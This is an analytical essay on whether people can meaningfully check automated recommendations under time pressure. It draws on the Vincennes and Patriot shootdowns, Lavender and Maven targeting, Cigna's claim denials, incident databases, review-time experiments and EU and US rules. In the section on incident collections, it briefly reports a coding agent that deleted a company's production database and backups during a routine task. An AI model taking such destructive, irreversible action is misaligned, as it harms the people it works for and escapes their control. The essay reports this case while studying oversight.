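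Much of the other evidence was consistent with either a fighter or an airliner. The aircraft came from an airfield that both used, flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. An airliner on that route would also fly towards the ship, and its pilots, busy with the climb, might not be listening to the emergency frequency. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

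Altitude was better evidence, since an attacking aircraft would be more likely to descend. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending, but the tapes show that it was climbing throughout. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, but the officer advising Rogers on air threats had a console that did. Crist concluded that a quick look at it would have exposed the mistake. The officer explained that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues and had to make a split-second recommendation.

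### Why the crew reported a descent

The investigators brought in medical experts, who suggested that stress had led one operator to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. The investigators also thought he might have read out distances that others heard as altitudes.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet he had not meant to ask about.

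The investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but one entry in their timeline fits the later explanation. About two minutes before the shooting, an operator briefly selected track 4474, an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380. This doesn't prove that the track numbers caused the false report. If they did, reading out the distance along with the track number would have been a good check, because an aircraft 110 miles away would be hard to confuse with one 12 miles away.

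It is also uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, given the many other doubts that remained. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis system's data. All of them were American officers judging an American crew, which they cleared of culpable conduct.

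The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Its captain saw the aircraft climbing, detected none of the radar signals he would expect from an F-14 and judged it not to be a threat. He did not pass on this judgement because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gun battle.

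### Patriot and Aegis practice

Patriot and Aegis can both classify a track, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire without human action unless somebody stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army and Navy use these automatic functions.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | Often left to the software | Several sailors take part, even when the software could do it |
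| Firing | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Doctrine prefers human decisions |
| Training | Critics described it as rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Error in the incident above | Crew accepted a wrong classification | Crew misread or misreported correct data |

In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong engagement, so the system's default setting does not explain every error. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a postwar Army briefing that gives another reason. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

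Two accidents in different wars are too few to show which service had the safer practice. The Navy's warning about faulty IFF also came three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. According to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Aegis was never able to identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The system recorded a climb and an IFF code that fitted an airliner, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was.

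The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire rate, 18% of engagements, unacceptable. That percentage is consistent with 11 engagements, made up of two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, credited Patriot with shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 48%. The panel judged the missile defence a substantial success, but according to SpaceNews it also concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

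### What it costs to wait

Waiting for better evidence can leave a crew without time for a second shot. On the *Vincennes*, 38 seconds passed between the turn of the key and the hit. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers four nautical miles in that time. The investigators believed that Iranian fighters might carry missiles with a range of 13 miles, so to stop a fighter before it could fire, Rogers would have had to decide when it was about 17 miles away. He decided about 50 seconds after the aircraft passed that point, which was later than the strictest defence of his ship allowed.

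An invented example shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose that one salvo stops a real attacker 80% of the time. A ship with time for two salvos then stops 96% of attackers, so a captain who waits until there is time for only one gives up 16 percentage points. If losing the ship and shooting at a friendly aircraft do equal harm, waiting is better when

q × c > (1 − q) × 0.16

where *q* is the chance that the aircraft is friendly or civilian, and *c* is the chance that waiting reveals this.

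| Chance that the aircraft is friendly | Waiting pays if it reveals at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never pays |
| 18% | 73% of mistakes |
| 50% | 16% of mistakes |

Below about 14%, firing at once is better than waiting, even if waiting would reveal every mistake. Ships under a mass attack, with no friendly aircraft nearby, should therefore fire early. Patriot crews in 2003 were near the middle row, if their overall record is a fair guide to a single track. Whether they should have waited depended on how much they could have learned in a few more seconds, and better communications could have helped them learn more.

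There was also a recent reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* in the same waters and killed 37 sailors. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that a commander in combat does not have time to both protect a ship and resolve every ambiguity.

### Twenty seconds and the Lavender system

The best-known claim about short reviews in target selection comes from Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as software that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group, and said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm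 that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In a September 2024 question-and-answer paper, Human Rights Watch warned that Israel's digital tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations and could lead to violations of the laws of war. The paper is a legal and technical analysis and does not separately measure review times.

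The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous recollection. Logs from the system could confirm or refute it, but Israel has not released any. The evidence that officers generally did only light checks is stronger than the evidence for the exact number of seconds, because their accounts support each other on that point.

If the account is right, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. The officers said the military knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Even a ten-minute check that only confirmed the target was a man would not detect a male civilian whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

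The accounts also suggest that the military could have changed the deadline. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. The longer review would take 20 officers, working ten hours a day, roughly a month. This assumes that officers reviewed every name once, which Abraham's sources do not establish. A month is a long delay in a war, but the military could shorten it by adding reviewers or marking fewer people.

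### Maven and the number of targets per hour

The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence reports, and helps staff find and process possible targets. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that an officer using it could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The 80-an-hour figure is a peak rate, and it does not show how much checking other people had done beforehand.

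Officers who approve targets faster make more mistakes an hour unless their checks improve. If 5% of approvals are wrong, an officer who approves 30 targets an hour makes an average of 1.5 mistakes an hour, and one who approves 80 makes four. To keep the average at 1.5 with 80 approvals, the share of wrong approvals would have to fall to about 1.9%.

Another study of Maven, published in August 2024 by Emelia Probasco, one of Kahn's co-authors, gives staffing figures. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used the system in a series of exercises and aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With about 20 people, the Corps reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If all 20 did nothing but make these decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each one at the rate of 1,000 an hour. That rate was a goal, and the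 comparison with 2003 measured output, not the accuracy of the review.

Less is known about Maven's use in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI model made by Anthropic was reportedly part of Maven and helped to generate targets. The organisation suggests that such targeting may have led to fatal mistakes, but any link between the model and particular deaths remains unconfirmed. It also notes that senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to ask about civilian casualties. Its article does not include any reply from Hegseth, or how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

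### Planning exercises and the argument for speed

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planning in a series of experiments called DASH. It reported that in the second experiment, held in 2025, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without it. In the third, human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best software's plans were viable.

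These are the Air Force's own results, and they compare the best software with human teams in general. They also measure the time taken to produce a plan, not the time a commander needs to check one. A commander who receives 30 times as many options may need more time to choose, or may look only at the one the software ranks first.

The military argument for speed is strongest when the enemy also moves quickly. A launcher that escapes during a review can kill people an hour later, and a force that always decides after its enemy may lose more of its own soldiers and prolong the war. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum review time but accepts that a delay could be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that fire at machine speed. If fewer than half of the human plans in the Air Force's test were viable, human planning is not a safe baseline either.

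One argument for longer review is that a strike cannot be undone, and software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets before anybody sees the results. A person who approves a target without time to look for contrary evidence adds little protection, but the record will still show human approval. Longer review also has military value, since a strike on the wrong building wastes a weapon and leaves the real target intact.

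Faster software can leave more time for review. If it cuts planning from 19 minutes to two, a commander could spend ten minutes checking the plan and still finish seven minutes sooner. The best performer in the strike-planning experiment described earlier similarly used the algorithm to leave time for improving its plan. Commanders are more likely to do this if their superiors reward them for sound decisions rather than for the number of targets they process.

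### What US policy and the UN talks require

US Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from that review.

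The directive sets no minimum time for a human decision. It requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the period and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. A system could meet that requirement even if the operator had only two seconds to approve the target. The United States has told other governments that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That flexibility makes sense for a system that intercepts rockets in flight, but it means inspectors have no figure to use when testing slower systems.

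The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only suggests targets to a planning staff, who then order a strike with a separate weapon. Maven and similar tools could therefore influence more decisions than many autonomous weapons do while being subject to fewer of the directive's checks.

A UN group of government experts has been negotiating possible rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate ends with a report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets, area and period of operation. Limiting the period of operation restricts how long a weapon may search for targets, but does not guarantee people a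 minimum time to review a target.

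## Whether failures really concentrate in time-critical systems

The crews who shot down the Tornado and Flight 655 had very little time, and so did the operator in Tempe. Accidents like these can't show that automated recommendations fail most often when decisions are urgent, because a list of them leaves out the urgent decisions that went well and the slow ones that went wrong without anyone noticing.

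Testing the claim requires measuring the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get past the human check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter the work of AI agents, lists a similar measure, "hazard per opportunity". To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to compare short and long decision windows where the recommendations are equally good and the stakes are equal. Otherwise, worse software could explain the difference, as could reviewers taking more care when lives are at risk.

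Two systems can make about the same number of errors and still need different amounts of checking. The same study cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How equal error rates produce unequal accident counts

In this invented example, two systems each make 100,000 recommendations, and their reviewers are equally good at catching errors:

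| | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers accept | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors that nobody corrects before they do harm | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful errors that someone investigates | 800 | 40 |
| Investigated errors that enter a public database | 600 | 10 |

The database would contain 60 times as many failures from the short-window system, even though the human check fails equally often in both systems. A factor of five arises because errors in the short-window system are harder to correct in time, which is a real difference in harm. The remaining factor of 12 comes entirely from differences in how failures are investigated and recorded. Investigators examine flight recorders after a plane crash, while a wrongly refused insurance claim may lead only to a letter of complaint.

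Raw counts can also hide a real concentration. If the long-window system made 100 times as many recommendations, it would have 1,000 database entries against 600 for the short-window system. The long-window system would look more dangerous even if its reviewers caught somewhat more of the errors.

### What the incident collections count

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, comes close to saying that failures concentrate in time-critical systems. It describes a "speed-oversight gap", in which AI systems act faster than people can monitor and approve their decisions. Its evidence is 226 publications, 40 of which concern who has control over a system. Those 40 include work on automation bias and on software that pursues the wrong goal, so they can't be read as a count of publications about speed. Thapa and colleagues note that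 their counts show how much has been written on a subject, not how often incidents happen. Their example of a grid operator who accepts an unsafe switching action under time pressure is hypothetical.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases. They labelled 60 "no timely intervention", meaning that people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. In 54 of the 60, the AI was working with high autonomy, taking the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. The label applied to 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones.

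The lack of time is part of the category's definition, so the apparent concentration may come from the definition itself. The pattern is reversed for errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people, which made up 16% of high-autonomy incidents and 25% of low-autonomy ones. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences because their counts cover only the failures that became public.

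High autonomy also doesn't imply urgency. In one of the 60 incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, during a routine task that didn't require such speed. Waiting for approval would have done the company little harm, whereas delaying a collision warning can kill people.

The collection consists mainly of software incidents, so it contains little about grids, vehicles or weapons. It is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

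According to Wang and colleagues, neither of the underlying databases records how many actions the AI took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one of them, the AI Incident Database, depends on journalism and over-represents events that attract attention. Some entries cover a single event and others combine several related ones. Hoffmann also classifies military targeting software as designed to cause harm, so a count of "failures of human oversight" under her scheme may leave out mistaken strikes.

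Even the raw counts by sector don't clearly fit the hypothesis. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the most affected sectors in one classified set of incidents as information and communication, transport, law enforcement, public administration, health and social work, and retail. Decisions in transport and parts of health care are often urgent, but those in retail and public administration seldom are. The list isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because we don't know how many recommendations were made in each sector.

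New reporting rules may make the records more uneven. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. Companies will have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, so it doesn't require a report when a grid operator catches a dangerous recommendation. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. EUROCONTROL's radar recordings are more useful here because they include ordinary advisories as well as accidents, but they don't show which advisories were wrong.

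### Cigna: 1.2 seconds without a physical deadline

Urgency may not be the main cause of poor checking. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describes a case where people had plenty of time but apparently did not check carefully. Software at the US health insurer Cigna compared the test or treatment on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the claim went to one of the company's own doctors for denial. Internal documents showed that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

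Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

Cigna (2023) replied that the reporting misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said the software matches codes, is neither AI nor an algorithm, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, that its doctors review the rest, and that the patient's doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. It had earlier told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds or give another figure in either published statement. When it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the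 process, it called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference here, because in either case it proposes a decision and a person signs it. Cigna also said in its defence that the reviews took place after patients had been treated, so there was no physical deadline.

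Workload and cost limited the review time. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, the full working time of about 78 doctors for two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about the price of many of the tests. The former Cigna executive who developed the system said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

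*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where software produces more work than people can review. Reviewers tire of approving requests and begin to do it by reflex. If overload is the main cause, failures should concentrate wherever queues are long, whether or not the decisions are urgent. The reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets would also fit this explanation.

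Nobody has published the share of Cigna's denials in this case that were wrong, so it does not provide a failure rate. ProPublica describes one wrong denial, of a $350 vitamin D test for a Maryland patient. He appealed, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and PBS News Hour reported that customers of US health insurers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

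If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, there would be 30,000 errors. If 5% of the affected patients appealed and won, 1,500 of those errors would be discovered. At the 0.2% rate, only 60 would be. An incident database might then record all the wrongful denials as a single entry, as it would a single car crash.

### More frequent, harder to catch or harder to reverse

The concentration claim combines three separate claims, which a simple formula can keep apart:

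harm per recommendation = p × (1 − c) × u

As before, *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The new term, *u*, is the share of accepted errors that nobody reverses before they do harm.

In the earlier invented model, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 15% of errors in five seconds and 75% in 30 seconds. If half of the accepted errors do harm in the short window and a tenth do in the long one, the short window leads to about 21 harmful errors per 1,000 recommendations and the long one to 1.3. The short window therefore produces about 17 times as many. The shorter check accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and the difficulty of reversing errors for a factor of five. Giving reviewers more time would reduce only the first factor.

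The claim that errors are more frequent (a higher *p*) has the weakest support. An emergency can raise the error rate by taking software outside the conditions it was built for. But information often improves as an event approaches, as TenneT's grid operators found with weather forecasts, and that would lower the error rate. None of the collections above gives the share of recommendations that were wrong in urgent and non-urgent work.

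There is better evidence, mainly from laboratory tasks such as luggage screening, that people catch fewer errors (a lower *c*) when they have less time. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether people also rely more on automation when time is short. A long window does not ensure a high catch rate. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had no short deadline and still left most silent defects in place.

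How hard an error is to reverse (*u*) depends on the action as much as on the decision window. A missile strike on an airliner cannot be undone, but a grid operator can often close a breaker again within minutes. Some slow decisions also do lasting harm, as the Post Office prosecutions did. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 42 incidents involved harm that the people affected could not undo or have put right, 22 at low autonomy and 20 at high. Some errors could be reversed but never are, which is probably true of most wrongful insurance denials.

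### A study that could decide between them

A simulator experiment could test the second and third claims. Three groups of trained operators would review the same 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong, under different conditions:

| Group | A recommendation arrives | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Every 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Queue | Every 30 seconds | None, but the queue must be empty at the end |
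| Ample time | Every 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Giving all three groups the same cases keeps the quality of the recommendations and the stakes equal. If the deadline group misses more errors than the other two, urgency itself is the problem. If the deadline and queue groups both miss more than the group with ample time, short review time is the cause, and an insurer's office could be as prone to missed errors as a control room. If all three miss about the same share, lack of time probably doesn't limit the check.

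The researchers would record the errors each group caught, the good recommendations it rejected and the time it took. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, suggests also tracking how often reviewers overrule the machine, compared with its measured error rate, and how many errors they find without its help. The second measure would show whether a reviewer who missed an error lacked time or skill.

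To test reversibility, the simulation would continue after each decision and let operators try to undo their mistakes. Half of the wrong recommendations would be for actions that are easy to undo, such as opening a breaker, and half for actions that are slow to undo, such as shutting down a generator that takes hours to restart. Every group would face both kinds, so the researchers could separate the effect of reversibility from the effect of the decision window's length.

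A study needs about 152 reviews of wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 75%, if the reviews are independent. Reviews by the same person are not independent, so with ten reviews per operator and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each group needs about 290 reviews, or 29 operators. TenneT's GridOptions tool had eight users in all when researchers tested it, so several grid companies would have to take part. The study would need fewer people if each operator worked under all three conditions, in varying order and with different cases each time.

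Testing whether recommendations are wrong more often in urgent systems requires data from live work, because experimenters choose the error rate in a simulator. Independent experts would check a random sample of recommendations from urgent and non-urgent systems, including those that nobody questioned and that led to no harm. To distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%, they would have to check about 2,200 recommendations of each kind. They would also need to judge each one on the information available at the time, without knowing the outcome, because a bad outcome makes a recommendation look worse.

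## Setting a minimum review time and auditing it

An organisation that has measured what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch at different review times can use the results to set a minimum review time. It chooses the share that reviewers must catch and finds the review time at which they catch it. It then adds the time needed to act and checks that the total fits within the time available.

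### Deriving the minimum

The target share should come from the harm that the organisation can tolerate. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and the organisation can accept 15 uncaught errors per 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers then have to catch 35 of every 50 errors, or 70%. On the invented curve used earlier, reviewers take 3 seconds to get oriented and never catch more than 80% of errors. The time they need to catch a share *C* is

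t = 3 − 10 × ln(1 − C/0.8)

| Share of errors to catch | Seconds of checking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13 |
| 60% | 17 |
| 70% | 24 |
| 75% | 31 |
| 80% | No time is long enough |

Suppose also that 95% of actions take no more than 15 seconds. The time required is then 24 + 15 = 39 seconds. If the time available is 60 seconds, the minimum fits with 21 seconds to spare.

If only 30 seconds are available, the minimum review time does not fit. Reviewers have 15 seconds to check, so they catch 56% of errors, and 22 per 1,000 get through instead of 15. Lowering the minimum to 15 seconds would make it fit but would not help reviewers catch more errors. The organisation has to decide whether it can accept 22 errors per 1,000, and its safety documents should give the catch rate as 56%.

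A minimum review time can also cause reviewers to miss the deadline when recommendations queue. If 120 recommendations an hour reach one reviewer at random times and each check takes 24 seconds, the average wait is 48 seconds and the total rises to 87 seconds, which exceeds the 60 available. Cutting the check to 20 seconds reduces the average wait to 20 seconds and the total to 55, although some recommendations will still wait much longer. The share of errors caught falls only from 70% to 65%. On a busy queue, a slightly shorter minimum can therefore prevent more harm than a longer one.

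The curve is uncertain. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors in 24 seconds, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 78%. If the true rate were 60% and the rest of the curve were lower in the same proportion, its ceiling would be 69%, and no minimum review time would reach the target.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people rejected a model's wrong predictions when given different amounts of time. The study asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using predictions from a model they were told was 85% accurate. Participants had to stay on each case for exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

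The fitted slope was one percentage point per second, so raising the share from 48% to 60% would take 12 more seconds. But the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.1 to 1.8 points per second, so the extra time could be anywhere from 7 seconds to two minutes. An organisation would need far more data to justify a minimum review time.

### The five-second floor for lethal decisions

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement. The minimum would apply to decisions that are not time-critical and involve attacks on people or "platforms" such as ships and aircraft. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons or require a longer wait. Systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells and missiles would be exempt because physical constraints determine how quickly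 they must act.

The five-second figure comes from two kinds of research and lies between the two limits they point to. Studies of drivers taking over from automation suggest that people gain almost no awareness of a situation in the first three seconds or so, and that their awareness keeps improving until about seven. In combat identification research, people were significantly worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

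The driver studies apply only partly. In the proposal's opening example, an officer may have to work out whether a radio signal really comes from the boat in a satellite image, which would probably take longer than looking up at the road. Even for driving, researchers recommend an average time budget of 8.7 seconds, well above the proposed minimum.

The combat identification result concerns a ten-second delay in position updates, which leaves people looking at old information. A reviewer who thinks for ten seconds in front of a live display still has current information, so the result is a reason to keep displays up to date but does not set an upper limit on review time.

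For comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. They had ten seconds for some aircraft and seven for others. The researchers chose these limits to put people under pressure, but both are longer than the proposed minimum.

The strongest evidence that a five-second minimum is too short comes from real cases that would have met it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had more than three and a half minutes. The officer who described his work with Lavender said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

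Another problem is that the exemption for incoming missiles depends on the software's classification, so the floor gives no protection when that classification is wrong. The Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the floor would not have applied to that engagement.

The minimum review time also counts elapsed time rather than attention, so an operator could approve ten recommendations together after five seconds, having spent an average of half a second on each.

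Critics can argue that any mandatory delay helps an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts this but replies that US forces already cope with delays from slow data links. A five-second delay matters little for a single target, since an aircraft flying at 380 knots covers about half a nautical mile in that time. It matters more if a crew must deal with many attackers one after another, since ten five-second reviews take 50 seconds. Commanders could waive the minimum then, but the proposal does not specify how long a waiver would last or who would review it.

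A low minimum may still be better than none, because it would rule out approvals made in a fraction of a second. But it would apply mainly to non-urgent decisions, where a reviewer could often have minutes. The five-second legal minimum could then become the normal review time for those decisions.

### Whether an enforced delay helps

A minimum review time makes people wait, but they may not use the wait to check the recommendation. To encourage checking, researchers have tested several designs, known as cognitive forcing, that make people think about a case before they can rely on the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

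Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a picture of a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it. Others waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was still processing the image. This last design was based on earlier evidence that people are more accurate when the algorithm they use is slow. The AI's suggestion was right 75% of the time.

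When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups (d = 0.36, a fairly small effect). Forcing raised the share of correct answers in these cases from 8% to 27%, but people working without AI reached 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Across all cases, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Those averages imply that people in the forcing groups were about five percentage points less accurate when the advice was right. They also rated the system as more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether a 30-second wait works better or worse than making people answer first.

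In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried to put extra time where it would help most by giving some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Their overall accuracy was 61%, no better than the 61.5% for people who always had about 18 seconds. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, accuracy was 37.5% with the extra time alone, about the same as the 36.4% with the fixed limit. It was 43.8% when people had the extra time and the display also showed that the AI's confidence was low. People without AI were right in 61.8% of those cases.

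Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation can also fail to protect the final decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people judged whether defendants were guilty, with an AI that was wrong about one of the three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the assessment and confirmed or changed their judgements, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment first. Few people fully adopted the wrong assessment. More often they chose a "medium" probability of guilt (67 of the 150).

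Judging first also had a disadvantage when the AI was right. Only 35% of people who judged first got both of those cases right on their own, compared with 63% of people who had already seen the AI's assessment.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

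The clearest evidence that people can wait without doing the work comes from a writing experiment. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked people to write an essay with an AI that at first would only coach them. For one group, the AI began to write text once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For another, it began after the same delay, whatever they had written. In the second group, the AI began writing for 60 people before they had finished. At that point, 38 of them had not met the first group's standard, and 16 had written nothing.

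The first group later found errors in AI-written passages faster than the second, with similar accuracy. However, the task had no deadline, and Su and colleagues recruited the second group separately, so some of the difference in speed may be due to who was in each group. Su and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhi and others in which early access to AI helped people think critically when time was short but could hinder this when they had enough time. Making people work alone first may therefore use up time they need in a short decision window.

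None of these experiments tested trained operators facing a physical deadline, but they suggest that an organisation should require a specific step, such as opening the reading most likely to contradict the recommendation, and use the minimum time as a backup. The minimum should apply only to accepting a recommendation, so that a reviewer who sees an obvious error can reject the recommendation at once.

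### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article, as adopted in 2024, sets no minimum review time.

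These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure, where the Act covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not govern purely military targeting software.

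McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should carry out this oversight or how anyone will enforce it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, gives more practical guidance in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which advises organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". However, it does not specify a length of time or offer a legal interpretation of the Act.

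The EDPS gives a good reason not to set a single minimum review time. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Some rules for a single task set a number, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets none. Because the AI Act covers such varied work, regulators could ask each organisation to justify its own minimum with a detection curve and a target catch rate.

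### An audit routine

The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how people and systems work together. An auditor checking review times needs the distribution of times, the share below the minimum, the share of seeded errors caught, the number of overrides and how many were correct, and the trend in all of these by shift and workload.

Suppose that a control room has a 24-second minimum and handles 6,000 recommendations in a month, including 120 seeded errors:

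| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| Recommendations an hour for each reviewer | 50 | 100 |
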